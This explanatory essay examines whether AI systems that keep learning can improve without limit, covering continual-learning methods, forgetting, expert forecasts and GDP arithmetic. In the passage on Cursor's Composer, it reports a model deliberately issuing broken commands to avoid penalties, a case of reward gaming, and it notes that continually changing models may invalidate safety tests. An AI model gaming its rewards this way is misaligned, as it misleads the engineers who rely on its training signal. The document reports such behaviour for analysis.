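# Whether AI that keeps learning can improve without limit, and what economists can responsibly forecast about it

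## What the claim says and what a forecaster has to decide

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as translating, programming or proving theorems. Most of its progress since about 2012 has come from machine learning, in which a program acquires a skill from examples or trial and error rather than from hand-written rules. The best-known systems are now general-purpose. A single system can draft contracts, write software and answer questions about biology, and successive generations have done these things better. Some people conclude from this record that, because AI systems keep learning, they can improve without limit.

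Economists run into the claim when they forecast growth, and published forecasts differ widely. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to *AI's phony war?*. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has predicted American growth of 10–15% a year, according to The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026). Anyone who takes "no ceiling" at face value will drift towards the higher figure, but whether they should depends on what they mean by "no ceiling".

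### How a system learns

General-purpose systems run on neural networks, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training sets the weights. The model makes a prediction, and an algorithm compares it with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

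Suppose a model with a single weight predicts the price of a flat by multiplying the floor area by that weight, which starts at $2,000 per square metre. A flat of 100 square metres sold for $300,000. The model predicts $200,000, so the algorithm moves the weight halfway towards the correct value of $3,000, to $2,500. The next prediction is $250,000, and the one after that is $275,000. The model improves on every pass, but its weight will never exceed $3,000, because at that point no error remains to correct. If flats of equal size sell for different prices in different districts, a model that uses only floor area will keep making mistakes however long it trains.

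Real models have billions of weights and are trained in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Welch explains in *The Promise and Perils of Continual Learning* that once people are using the model, its weights stay fixed until the next training run. The model can still adapt to what a user gives it (in-context learning), but this doesn't change its weights.

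"AI keeps learning" may mean only that companies keep training new models. It may also mean continual learning, where a system gains lasting knowledge or skill from new experience after its main training, without losing what it learned before. Specialists disagree about how much the lack of continual learning matters. In Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls it a "huge huge problem", and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas expects a satisfying solution in 2026.

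### Who says that AI has no ceiling

The purest version of the claim comes from David Silver, a central figure in the Google DeepMind programs that beat the best human players at Go. He left in January 2026 to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. A person familiar with his thinking told Kahn (2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*) that the company aims to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In *Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, promises a system able to "endlessly discover knowledge and skills, without relying on human data". Sequoia is promoting a company it has invested in, but there is also an argument behind the claim.

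*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that present AI systems learn mostly from what people have written, and that the supply of human text good enough to improve a strong system is running out. People also grade the outputs, and they cannot reward a strategy whose merit they fail to see, a limit Silver and Sutton call an "impenetrable ceiling". Their remedy is for systems to learn from their own actions and from rewards based on real-world results, such as an exam result or the measured strength of a new material. This data gets better as the system does. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more. Another is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing itself and which they credit with "potentially unlimited scalability".

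This is a good argument that AI can get past the ceiling that human graders impose, but it doesn't show that no other ceiling exists. Chess is a finite game with a best possible way to play it, so even AlphaZero's results have an upper bound. Silver and Sutton also concede that earlier systems of this type, which were strong in simulated worlds with a precise score, never succeeded on messier real problems.

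Other versions of the claim rest on computing power. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made one in *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (MIT Technology Review, April 2026). He says training a leading model took roughly 10¹⁴ operations when he began work on AI in 2010 and takes more than 10²⁶ now, a trillionfold rise, and he calls the explosion "still only just beginning". Amodei told the Financial Times "There's no end to the rainbow", referring to the gains from making models and their training runs larger (reported in The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*).

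### Four meanings of "unbounded"

"No ceiling" could mean at least four things, and these people do not all mean the same one. Evidence for one claim may give no support to another.

The claim could mean that there is no limit at all, as Silver's word "endlessly" suggests. A single hard limit at any level would refute it, and physics may impose one. Tom's Guide's *The 'Hapsburg AI' effect* mentions the energy that thinking consumes, and problems such as detailed weather prediction that perhaps nobody can solve faster than by letting them play out. But a forecaster who has to produce a number for 2035 can mostly ignore this question, because a ceiling a thousand times above present systems would not change the number.

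The claim could mean that AI won't reach a limit soon, which is the version that matters for most forecasts. "We don't see anything slowing down," Amodei said in the same interview. This version allows for a limit further off, but it is still uncertain. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress between now and 2030 slows or levels off, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates sharply.

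A bolder reading is that nothing limits the speed of the gains, so improvements keep arriving faster. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) attributes roughly this belief to the industry. It notes that "exponential" means a number that goes up faster and faster, though people often use the word for any number that goes up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told finance officials in October 2026 that AI and science as a whole would speed up in the coming years, according to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026).

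Finally, "no ceiling" could mean no limit to economic value. Here Amodei argues for a limit. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he says Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025, but that the curve can't go on forever: "The GDP is only so large." The arithmetic supports him, since three more years of tenfold growth would bring revenue to about $10 trillion in 2028, and a fourth would bring it to $100 trillion, more than three times the current output of the United States.

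### Three learners that never stop

Endless learning does not seem to establish any of the four, as three imaginary learners illustrate. Each goes through round after round of learning, and its score rises every round.

The capped learner scores 100(1 − 1/n) after n rounds. The logarithmic learner scores log₂(n), the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to n. The doubling learner starts at 1 and doubles its score every round, so after n rounds it scores 2ⁿ.

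| Rounds (n) | Capped learner | Logarithmic learner | Doubling learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 50 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 90 | 3.3 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 99 | 6.6 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999 | 19.9 | a number with 301,030 digits |

The capped learner keeps improving but never reaches 100, so continued learning doesn't imply that improvement has no limit. It doesn't imply that any limit is far off either, because after a hundred rounds this learner has only one point left to gain, however many rounds follow.

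The logarithmic learner has no ceiling, so it will eventually reach any score. But each further point takes twice as many rounds as the point before, and after a million rounds it has not quite reached 20. It needs about 2¹⁰⁰ rounds to overtake the capped learner, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion rounds a second. The absence of a ceiling therefore doesn't determine how fast a learner improves, and an unbounded learner can be worse than a bounded one for any purpose a forecaster has.

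Some real AI systems appear to learn logarithmically. Amodei says that other companies have reported scores on mathematics contests that rise "log-linear" with training time, meaning that each doubling of training adds about the same number of points, and that Anthropic sees this pattern in a wide variety of tasks. (On a contest with a maximum score, the line must eventually flatten.) Suleyman's trillionfold increase in computation, which is about 40 doublings, would raise the logarithmic learner's score by about 40 points. The formula doesn't measure what a point is worth in practice, and a small rise may be enough to turn an unreliable assistant into one that a firm can trust with its accounts unsupervised. The learner can also improve steadily if the number of rounds doubles every year, gaining one point a year for as long as somebody can pay for the doubling.

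Only the doubling learner improves as the boldest version of the claim requires, and it does so because the example stipulates doubling. All three learners keep learning, so continued learning doesn't explain the difference. Early results wouldn't identify the doubling learner either. After six rounds, the capped learner leads with 83, while the doubling learner has 64 and the logarithmic learner has 2.6. The doubling learner takes the lead only in the seventh round. Even if a score doubles forever, translating it into economic value requires economic analysis.

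### From capability to output

Capability is what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year, and GDP growth is its yearly percentage change, adjusted for inflation. A capability that nobody uses adds nothing to GDP, while a new data centre counts towards GDP in the year it is built, even if the models it runs turn out to be useless.

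Output can grow because more people work, because they have more machines and buildings to work with, or because the same people and machines produce more. Economists measure the last of these as total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. In the usual accounting, output growth equals TFP growth plus the growth of capital and of labour, each weighted by its share of income. For example, in an economy where capital earns a third of income and labour two thirds, if capital grows by 3%, labour by 0.6% and TFP by 1%, output grows by 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4%. AI can add to growth through capital, when firms invest in chips and data centres, and through TFP, when firms produce more with the workers and equipment they already have. Robots or software that replace workers blur the line between capital and labour, but the same accounting still applies.

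How much a productivity gain in one part of the economy raises total output depends on the size of that part. In a simple example from the Korea Times, manufacturing, law and banking make up roughly 20% of the American and British economies. If productivity doubles in those sectors and nothing else changes, an economy of 100 grows to 80 + 40 = 120, a rise of 20%. This may overstate the gain, because it assumes that customers will buy twice as much of what those sectors sell. It may also understate it, because it assumes that AI has almost no effect on care, construction or hospitality. Both assumptions are open to dispute, but a forecaster has to assume something about demand and about the other sectors.

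Even careful readers confuse level effects with growth effects. A level effect is a one-time rise in output, after which growth returns to its old rate, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate itself. For example, suppose two economies both start with output of 100 and would grow at 2% a year without AI. In the first, AI raises output to 10% above that path over five years and then adds nothing further. In the second, it permanently raises growth from 2% to 3%.

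| Years from now | No AI | One-time 10% gain | Growth of 3% for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110.4 | 121.4 | 115.9 |
| 10 | 121.9 | 134.1 | 134.4 |
| 30 | 181.1 | 199.2 | 242.7 |

For the first five years, the economy with the one-time gain grows at about 4% a year and looks like the stronger of the two. After ten years the two are almost level, and after thirty the other is far ahead. An observer therefore cannot tell from a few years of fast growth which kind of effect is under way.

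The figures in Anthropic's scenarios for 2030, which Clark presented in October 2026, are easy to misread. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* puts American GDP that year at $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one, at 2025 prices. These figures are 1.6%, 8.3% and 32.4% above a path without AI. Report, drawing on Reuters, gives the extreme case as a rise of almost 50%. Both percentages for the extreme case are right, because 32.4% is the gain over a 2030 without AI and almost 50% is the gain over today. The extreme scenario also has growth reaching 15% a year. But going from just over $30 trillion to $44.4 trillion takes average growth of only 8–10%, depending on whether one counts from 2025 or 2026, so the economy would have to reach 15% late in the period. The 2030 figure can't tell us whether it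 could hold that pace afterwards.

### The questions a forecast has to answer

Between "AI keeps learning" and a figure for GDP lie five questions.

1. Do the systems in use keep learning, or do their makers replace them with newly trained ones?
2. Do the gains continue, and how much does each further round of training bring?
3. Will the data, the computing power and the money for those rounds be there?
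4. Do firms and households put the resulting capability to use, and how fast?
5. What does that use add to output, compared with what and by which year?

AI could still have large economic effects if the answer to the first question is "no". Amodei thinks that AI companies could earn trillions of dollars without continual learning, because broad training plus in-context learning may already cover most of what an employee picks up on the job. A "no" to one of the later questions would be harder to work around. If a forecaster gives each of the five questions an 80% chance of a favourable answer, given favourable answers to the ones before, the chance that all five are favourable is only about 33%. In practice, answers come in degrees, and a half-favourable answer still leaves some growth.

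Anthropic's "substantial" scenario illustrates such a half-favourable outcome. AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030 and does most of that work autonomously where businesses use it, but companies do not adopt it for every task it could do. Output ends up 8.3% higher than without AI. The extreme scenario, in which output ends up 32.4% higher, also requires AI systems to improve themselves repeatedly, take over nearly all knowledge tasks and spread rapidly through every knowledge-based occupation, according to Financial Express.

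## Find out whether the systems in use keep learning

The answer to the first of the five questions depends on what "learning" means, because people use the word for at least four ways a system can change after its release. Researchers have broadened the term too. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how research has moved from methods that change a model's weights to methods that also change the memory, skill libraries and other software around the model. A company can therefore truthfully announce continual learning even if the model's weights stay the same.

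| Way of changing | What persists | Who benefits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Nothing after the session | The user in that session | Computing power to process a long input |
| Stored notes and retrieval | Text outside the model | Usually one user or one firm | Writing, updating and finding the right notes |
| Retraining and a new release | New weights | Everyone who uses the new version | A training run and a fresh round of tests |
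| Weight updates from use | New weights, within hours or days | All users, or one firm with its own copy | Constant training and testing |

### From a single session to new weights

In-context learning can be impressive, but it is temporary. A model reads its input as tokens (words or pieces of words), and its context window is the number of tokens it can consider at once. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about a 300-page book, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, and a handful of examples can teach the model a new notation or writing style. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, describes writing an essay with a model, paragraph by paragraph. The model's suggestions were bad until he showed it a paragraph he had rewritten himself, and then they became good. By the end of the session, the model had lost this feel for his taste. Some context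 windows now hold one or two million tokens, but long inputs take a lot of computation. The standard design compares each token with the ones before it, so an input twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons.

Notes stored outside the model survive the session. Software saves the text and later puts the relevant parts back into the context window. Retrieval does the same with larger collections, such as a firm's documents or the web. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's notes have developed. In 2024 ChatGPT mostly saved a fact when the user gave it a strong cue, and the facts became outdated, so it might still respond as if a user were in Singapore after the trip had ended. Since 2025 a background process has written notes from past conversations, and the version launched in June 2026 also revises them as time passes. OpenAI could offer this to free users only after cutting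 the computing power needed to serve them to about a fifth. Users can read and correct a summary of the notes, which they could not do with a model's weights.

But notes hold only what someone can put into words. Patel compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written advice. Even in programming, where most of the work is text, he found that the assistant Claude Code would often undo an improvement that had taken work to reach, because the reason for it was missing from the session summary.

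Retraining changes the model itself. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes full retraining as too expensive for frequent updates, so developers also continue training an existing model on new material, often mixed with some of the old. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. According to *Transformer*, an adapter needs no more memory than a short iPhone video, but the method works poorly for large changes in a model's skills. If the developer collects a user's correction and trains on it, the correction can reach everyone, but not until the next release.

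The strongest method shortens that wait to hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, uses it for its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, checks the new version for lost abilities and releases it if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours, and the company reports modest gains from it in trials with users.

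Cursor's Composer is an example of continual learning in a real product, though people have to supervise it closely. Composer learned to issue broken commands on purpose when it would probably fail a task, because Cursor discarded cases with broken commands and so never penalised them. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it didn't write. Engineers found both problems and changed the rewards.

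All of Composer's users share the improved weights. Personal weights for each user would cost far more, because a provider saves money by running many people's requests through the same weights together. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so personal copies for a million users would need a million terabytes of storage. Firms with valuable specialist work might pay for their own copy, but a free chatbot probably couldn't work this way unless the personal part were very small.

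### Why new training damages old skills

The one-weight model of flat prices shows the main technical problem, catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the model has reached the correct weight for its city, $3,000 per square metre, and then trains on a second city where flats cost $1,000 per square metre. With the same halfway steps as before, the weight falls to $2,000, then $1,500, then $1,250. Each step improves the model's predictions for the second city, but after three steps its estimate for a 100-square-metre flat in the first city has fallen from $300,000 to $125,000. The algorithm measured errors only on the new examples, so nothing kept the weight near its old value. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* gives the same explanation for full-sized networks.

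Researchers have three standard remedies. Rehearsal mixes old examples with new ones. In the flat model, alternating between the cities leaves the weight swinging between about $1,667 and $2,333, which is wrong for both. Rehearsal also requires keeping the old data, which may include private data. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. A strong penalty would keep the weight near $3,000, so the model would never learn the second city. Adding capacity works better here, since a model with a separate weight for each city can be right about both. Real networks have room for such separation, but Chen and colleagues point out that it weakens the transfer of knowledge between tasks and that the added parts take up more storage as tasks accumulate.

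A network can also lose its ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. The best-known work on this is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, which Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues published in Nature in 2024. One cause is a buildup of dead units. Many networks use units that pass on positive signals and otherwise output zero. If earlier training leaves a unit at zero for every input, small changes to its incoming weights no longer affect the error, so the algorithm stops adjusting them. A network that trains on task after task can accumulate many of these units. Dohare and Sutton's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few little-used units. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton now says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual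 backpropagation.

Both problems may be milder in large models. Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that researchers long studied networks too small to be representative. Large language models go through several very different stages of training, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. Wider networks forget less, partly because the updates for different tasks overlap less, and broad pre-training helps more as models grow. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more, but the success of multi-stage training seems to me-

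rit more weight. That success has limits as evidence, though, because engineers choose the data for each stage and often mix in older material. A system that learned from whatever its users happened to do would lack that protection.

Lampinen thinks the larger gap is now in learning that builds on itself. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, while language models don't reliably learn a new field quickly despite all the related tasks they have trained on.

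### Recent remedies

Most recent designs try to confine new knowledge to a part of the model where it does little damage. In sparse memory fine-tuning, which Jessy Lin and colleagues proposed in 2025, the model has a bank of memory slots. Each input uses only a few of them, and training on new material changes only those few.

Google's designs let different parts of a model change at different speeds. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a model with a small memory network that changes its own weights during use when an input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) extends the idea by treating a model as a set of smaller learning problems nested inside one another. Its experimental model, Hope, has a chain of blocks in which the fast ones change after every short stretch of text and the slow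 ones change rarely, which protects older knowledge.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment in which a model had to learn Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few written sources. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost much of its Manchu after learning Kalamang, while a version with three speeds of memory kept nearly all of it. This is encouraging, but the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Google was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Google's tests also didn't cover whether Hope could learn new skills in real-world settings.

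*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) then proposed a schedule for moving knowledge from fast memory to slow, which Google Research (2026) presented to a wider audience in a post on 27 October. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes the steps. While "awake", the model holds new information in fast memory. While "asleep", it takes no input and opens up unused weights, trains them to reproduce what the fast memory holds, and clears the fast memory for reuse. It then generates practice examples that combine knowledge from different fields, filters them and trains on the best. When the model learned new languages one after another, its performance on the earlier ones hardly dropped, whereas standard fine-tuning made the model forget them. People still set the training rules, and Google had not put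 the method into a product when it published the post.

Other methods change what the model studies. MIT News describes SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data from a new text and works out how best to learn from it. In Synapse, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, a second model writes news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers about events the first model has never seen. The researchers tested it on invented events set in 2030 to 2035, so that no model could already know the answers. Inc. Russia reports that the open model Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions correctly after Synapse training, against 54% with one of the best alternatives. But the updated models were sometimes worse at exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking these up in a database worked better.

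A model can edit its weights without training. In November 2026, researchers from six American universities gave a 27-billion-weight model a set of maths problems and access to its own weights. Its best edit raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Anyone citing this as evidence of endless improvement would need a second experiment in which each edit builds on the last.

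### When the weights have to change

If notes could do everything that new weights can, forgetting would matter much less. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares updating notes with training weights. It ran eight methods, mostly on one model with 8 billion weights. Some rewrote the model's instructions or notes, some trained its weights, and some compressed its context. The model went through a series of stages, and after each one the researchers tested it on every stage.

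They measured forgetting as backward transfer, the average change in a model's scores on earlier tasks between when it learned each one and the end of the series. Suppose a model scores 80 on task A just after learning it and 70 on task B just after learning B. After learning task C, it scores 60 on A and 65 on B, so backward transfer is (−20 − 5)/2 = −12.5 points. Forward transfer measures whether earlier lessons help with later ones, by comparing the model's score on a task it has not yet trained on with the original model's score on that task.

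No method did best in every case. One series trained systems on software tools, then financial questions, then biology. A method that rewrote the instructions improved the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage, so systems that learn by rewriting text can forget too. Only one method finished with all three scores at or above their starting level. It trained the weights while keeping the model's answers close to its earlier ones.

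That caution was a weakness when facts changed. The researchers took four monthly snapshots of Wikipedia and trained the model on facts that had changed between them. The cautious method lowered the model's score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning beat the untrained model by up to 6.2 points on the changed facts, without a similar loss on the rest. But it did badly at predicting share prices from company filings, where the reward was mostly noise.

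Notes were most useful for practical procedures. In chains of three actions in Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it, a playbook of advice from earlier attempts raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%. On chains of ten, success was close to zero with or without it. The paper concludes that methods based on instructions and notes are not enough by themselves in most of these settings. Larger models may use notes much better, so I would not extend that-

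 or any other result from so small a model- to the leading systems.

### The experts' dispute

Patel's essay is the best-known case for treating the gap as a bottleneck. He argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. He thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared, whereas Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that such jobs would be automated within five years even if progress stalled. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. He expects the value of AI to jump sharply when that happens, because copies of one model could pool what they learn in different jobs.

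Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that the gap is a major obstacle, according to Transformer. In November 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Transformer quotes Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, as saying that the field is "three or four or five" big papers from solving continual learning. Karpathy is often grouped with Sutskever because he said in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was a decade away. But that estimate was for AGI as a whole, and his description of continual learning sounds much closer to a solution.

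Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem is easier than it looks, and his colleague Douglas went further in his prediction for 2026. Both have probably seen unpublished results, but they work for a company that gains from optimism about AI. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, doubts that the problem needs a separate solution and expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. *When Memories Get Good* argues more modestly that better notes and longer context windows will make this sort of learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027.

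Patel and Lambert disagree partly about the facts and partly about the standard to apply. Patel wants an AI video editor that after six months understands his channel as well as a human editor would. Lambert would accept any route to the same performance. The factual question is how much of a job an AI can pick up from broad training, long inputs and good notes. Patel's evidence was over a hundred hours of his own attempts with models from mid-2025 and earlier, which is limited and now dated. His point about skills that nobody can write down holds up better, because a longer context window doesn't solve that problem.

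### How the prediction for 2026 turned out

The quoted forecast from Douglas doesn't define "satisfying", so its score depends on the definition one chooses.

The prediction came true if useful notes between sessions are enough, but ChatGPT had such notes in 2024, so he can hardly have meant this. It also came true if one product that updates its weights from use is enough, because Composer did so by March 2026. In February, Elon Musk's company xAI promised that its Grok 4.2 model would improve weekly from use, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), which is weak evidence because it is a retailer's blog. Inc. Russia reports that a start-up called Trajectory sells automatic retraining of open models on feedback from use, and that its customers include Nvidia and the legal AI company Harvey. Trajectory's founders stress that people keep control of the training.

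The natural reading is stricter and requires a general-purpose system that can keep learning in many kinds of job. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have launched one by early December 2026, though OpenAI improved its notes and Google published research. On this reading the prediction has almost certainly failed, with less than four weeks of the year left. Patel expected a "broken early version" to come first, which fits the events of 2026 better. It is too early to judge his date of 2032.

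A company could have a working method and hold it back because of cost or safety concerns, so the lack of a product doesn't prove that the laboratories lack a method. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many techniques for testing and aligning models assume that the model stays the same. The computer scientist Yejin Choi similarly warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that keeps changing.

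For now, a forecaster should assume that general-purpose systems gain new skills mainly when their makers release new versions, and that notes provide some improvement between releases. Specialised products can improve faster where users give quick, clear feedback, as programmers do.

### Questions to ask about a system that "keeps learning"

1. **What changes?** It could be the current input, a file of notes or the weights. If the answer is "the system", ask which part.
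2. **Is the lesson still there tomorrow?** Teach the system something, open a new session and test it without a reminder. Then try from another person's account, to find out who else benefits.
3. **What did it lose?** Ask for scores on old tasks before and after the update. A gain on the new task alone says nothing about forgetting.
4. **Do the gains accumulate?** Ten updates that each start from the same original model are ten separate experiments. Ask for the score after ten updates in a row.
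5. **What do people still do?** Find out who chooses the data, sets the rewards and approves each release. If engineers do all three, their time limits how fast the system can learn.
6. **How does the developer measure success?** Composer's broken commands protected its rewards without helping anyone. Look for a result that users care about and that the training did not reward directly.
7. **What does each update cost, and how many users share it?** An update that pays for itself across a million users may be far too expensive for one.

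## Judge how far continued learning can carry a system

Even if continual learning works and a system gains lasting skill from everything it does, its gains could run out. The task may have a best possible score, the feedback may be slow or misleading, the system's memory is finite, and the world may change as fast as the system learns. Whether these limits matter for a forecast depends heavily on the kind of work.

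### Tasks with a best possible score

AlphaZero is the clearest example of a system that kept learning. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started with random moves, knowing only the rules. As it played itself, the training algorithm adjusted its neural network to predict results better and to prefer the moves favoured by a search through possible continuations. The improved network then played the next games. Training ran for 700,000 steps for each type of game, and AlphaZero surpassed earlier champion programs well before the end.

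| Game | Program it passed | Training needed to pass it | Final match of 100 games (won–drawn–lost) | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours (300,000 steps) | 28–72–0 against Stockfish | 100 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo | under 2 hours (110,000 steps) | 90–2–8 against Elmo | 402 |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours (165,000 steps) | 60–0–40 against AlphaGo Zero | 70 |

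The last column converts the match results to Elo, the usual rating scale for chess players. A player who scores a share s of the available points leads by 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)) Elo points. A draw in chess counts as half a point, so AlphaZero's 28 wins and 72 draws against Stockfish gave it 64 of the 100 available points, a lead of 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or about 100 Elo points. That was only a quarter of its lead in shogi, even though it lost eight games in shogi and none in chess.

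Draws explain the difference. Experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, so even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who makes no losing mistakes. In its first four hours of training, AlphaZero went from random moves to the level of a world-champion program. After the rest of its training, which took more than four hours, it led that program by only about 100 points. (The match allowed more thinking time than the tests during training, so the two can't be compared exactly.) Extrapolating from the first four hours would have greatly overestimated its final strength.

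Other tasks have a ceiling because the necessary information doesn't exist yet. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. Jain (2025) points out in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that sometimes even a model with perfect knowledge and reasoning couldn't know what the user will do next. Cursor therefore trained Tab to withhold suggestions that were unlikely to be right. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and making no suggestion scores 0. A suggestion with a chance p of acceptance then scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so it is worth showing only if p is above 25%.

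The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54. Fewer unwanted suggestions make the product noticeably better to use, but the model made hardly any more suggestions that users accepted.

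The usual reply is that a system nearing the ceiling on one task can move to a harder one. AlphaZero's designers took a method first developed for Go and applied it to chess and shogi, and Cursor went from predicting single edits to training Composer, which carries out whole programming jobs. In both cases, though, people chose the new task. AlphaZero's skill also didn't transfer between games. Each game needed its own network, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

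### Slow and misleading feedback

AlphaZero's chess training took about 44 million games over roughly nine hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). That is about 1,360 results a second, all of them correct because the rules determine who won. In most work, feedback is far slower and less reliable. A bank, for example, may wait years to find out whether a loan was a good idea.

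One reply is that many copies of a system can pool their experience, as Patel expects. Pooling works well when feedback is noisy. Suppose one version of a model succeeds at 50% of its tasks and another at 51%. Each version needs about 20,000 tasks before the difference is twice its standard error, the usual rough test for ruling out luck. A single user with 30 tasks a day would need more than three and a half years to compare the two versions, while 10,000 such users would need just over three hours. For comparison, Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

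Pooling helps less when feedback is slow. If each result takes six months to arrive, 10,000 copies produce 20,000 results a year, but the system still has only two chances a year to try something, see what happened and build on it. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring rarer but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

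Cursor reported modest gains for Composer. The share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Small gains can add up, but the share of edits that stay cannot exceed 100%. If it had started at 80%, ten successive gains of 2.28% would bring it to that limit. Learning from users also explains only part of Composer's progress. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reports that the company credited the later Composer 2.5 to larger-scale training, more advanced practice environments and new learning methods.

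Pooling feedback doesn't help if everyone's feedback is wrong in the same direction. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested this in 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year. In each run, a small language model did 30 simulated online shopping or customer service tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the model judged its own work, it improved for a while and then got worse. Kongsilp also built separate judges that read the users' reactions. One of them mistook polite resignation for satisfaction, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A more careful judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs performed nearly as well as those trained on the true results, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of the self-judged runs because clear verdicts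 were scarce.

The customer-service result is worse for pooling. These customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked, and 80% of the lessons it learned were failures for which a customer had thanked it. A million such customers would have been no more informative than one. The models were tiny and the users simulated, so the numbers won't carry over to leading systems, but the problem will arise wherever users can't check the work, as is likely with medical and legal advice.

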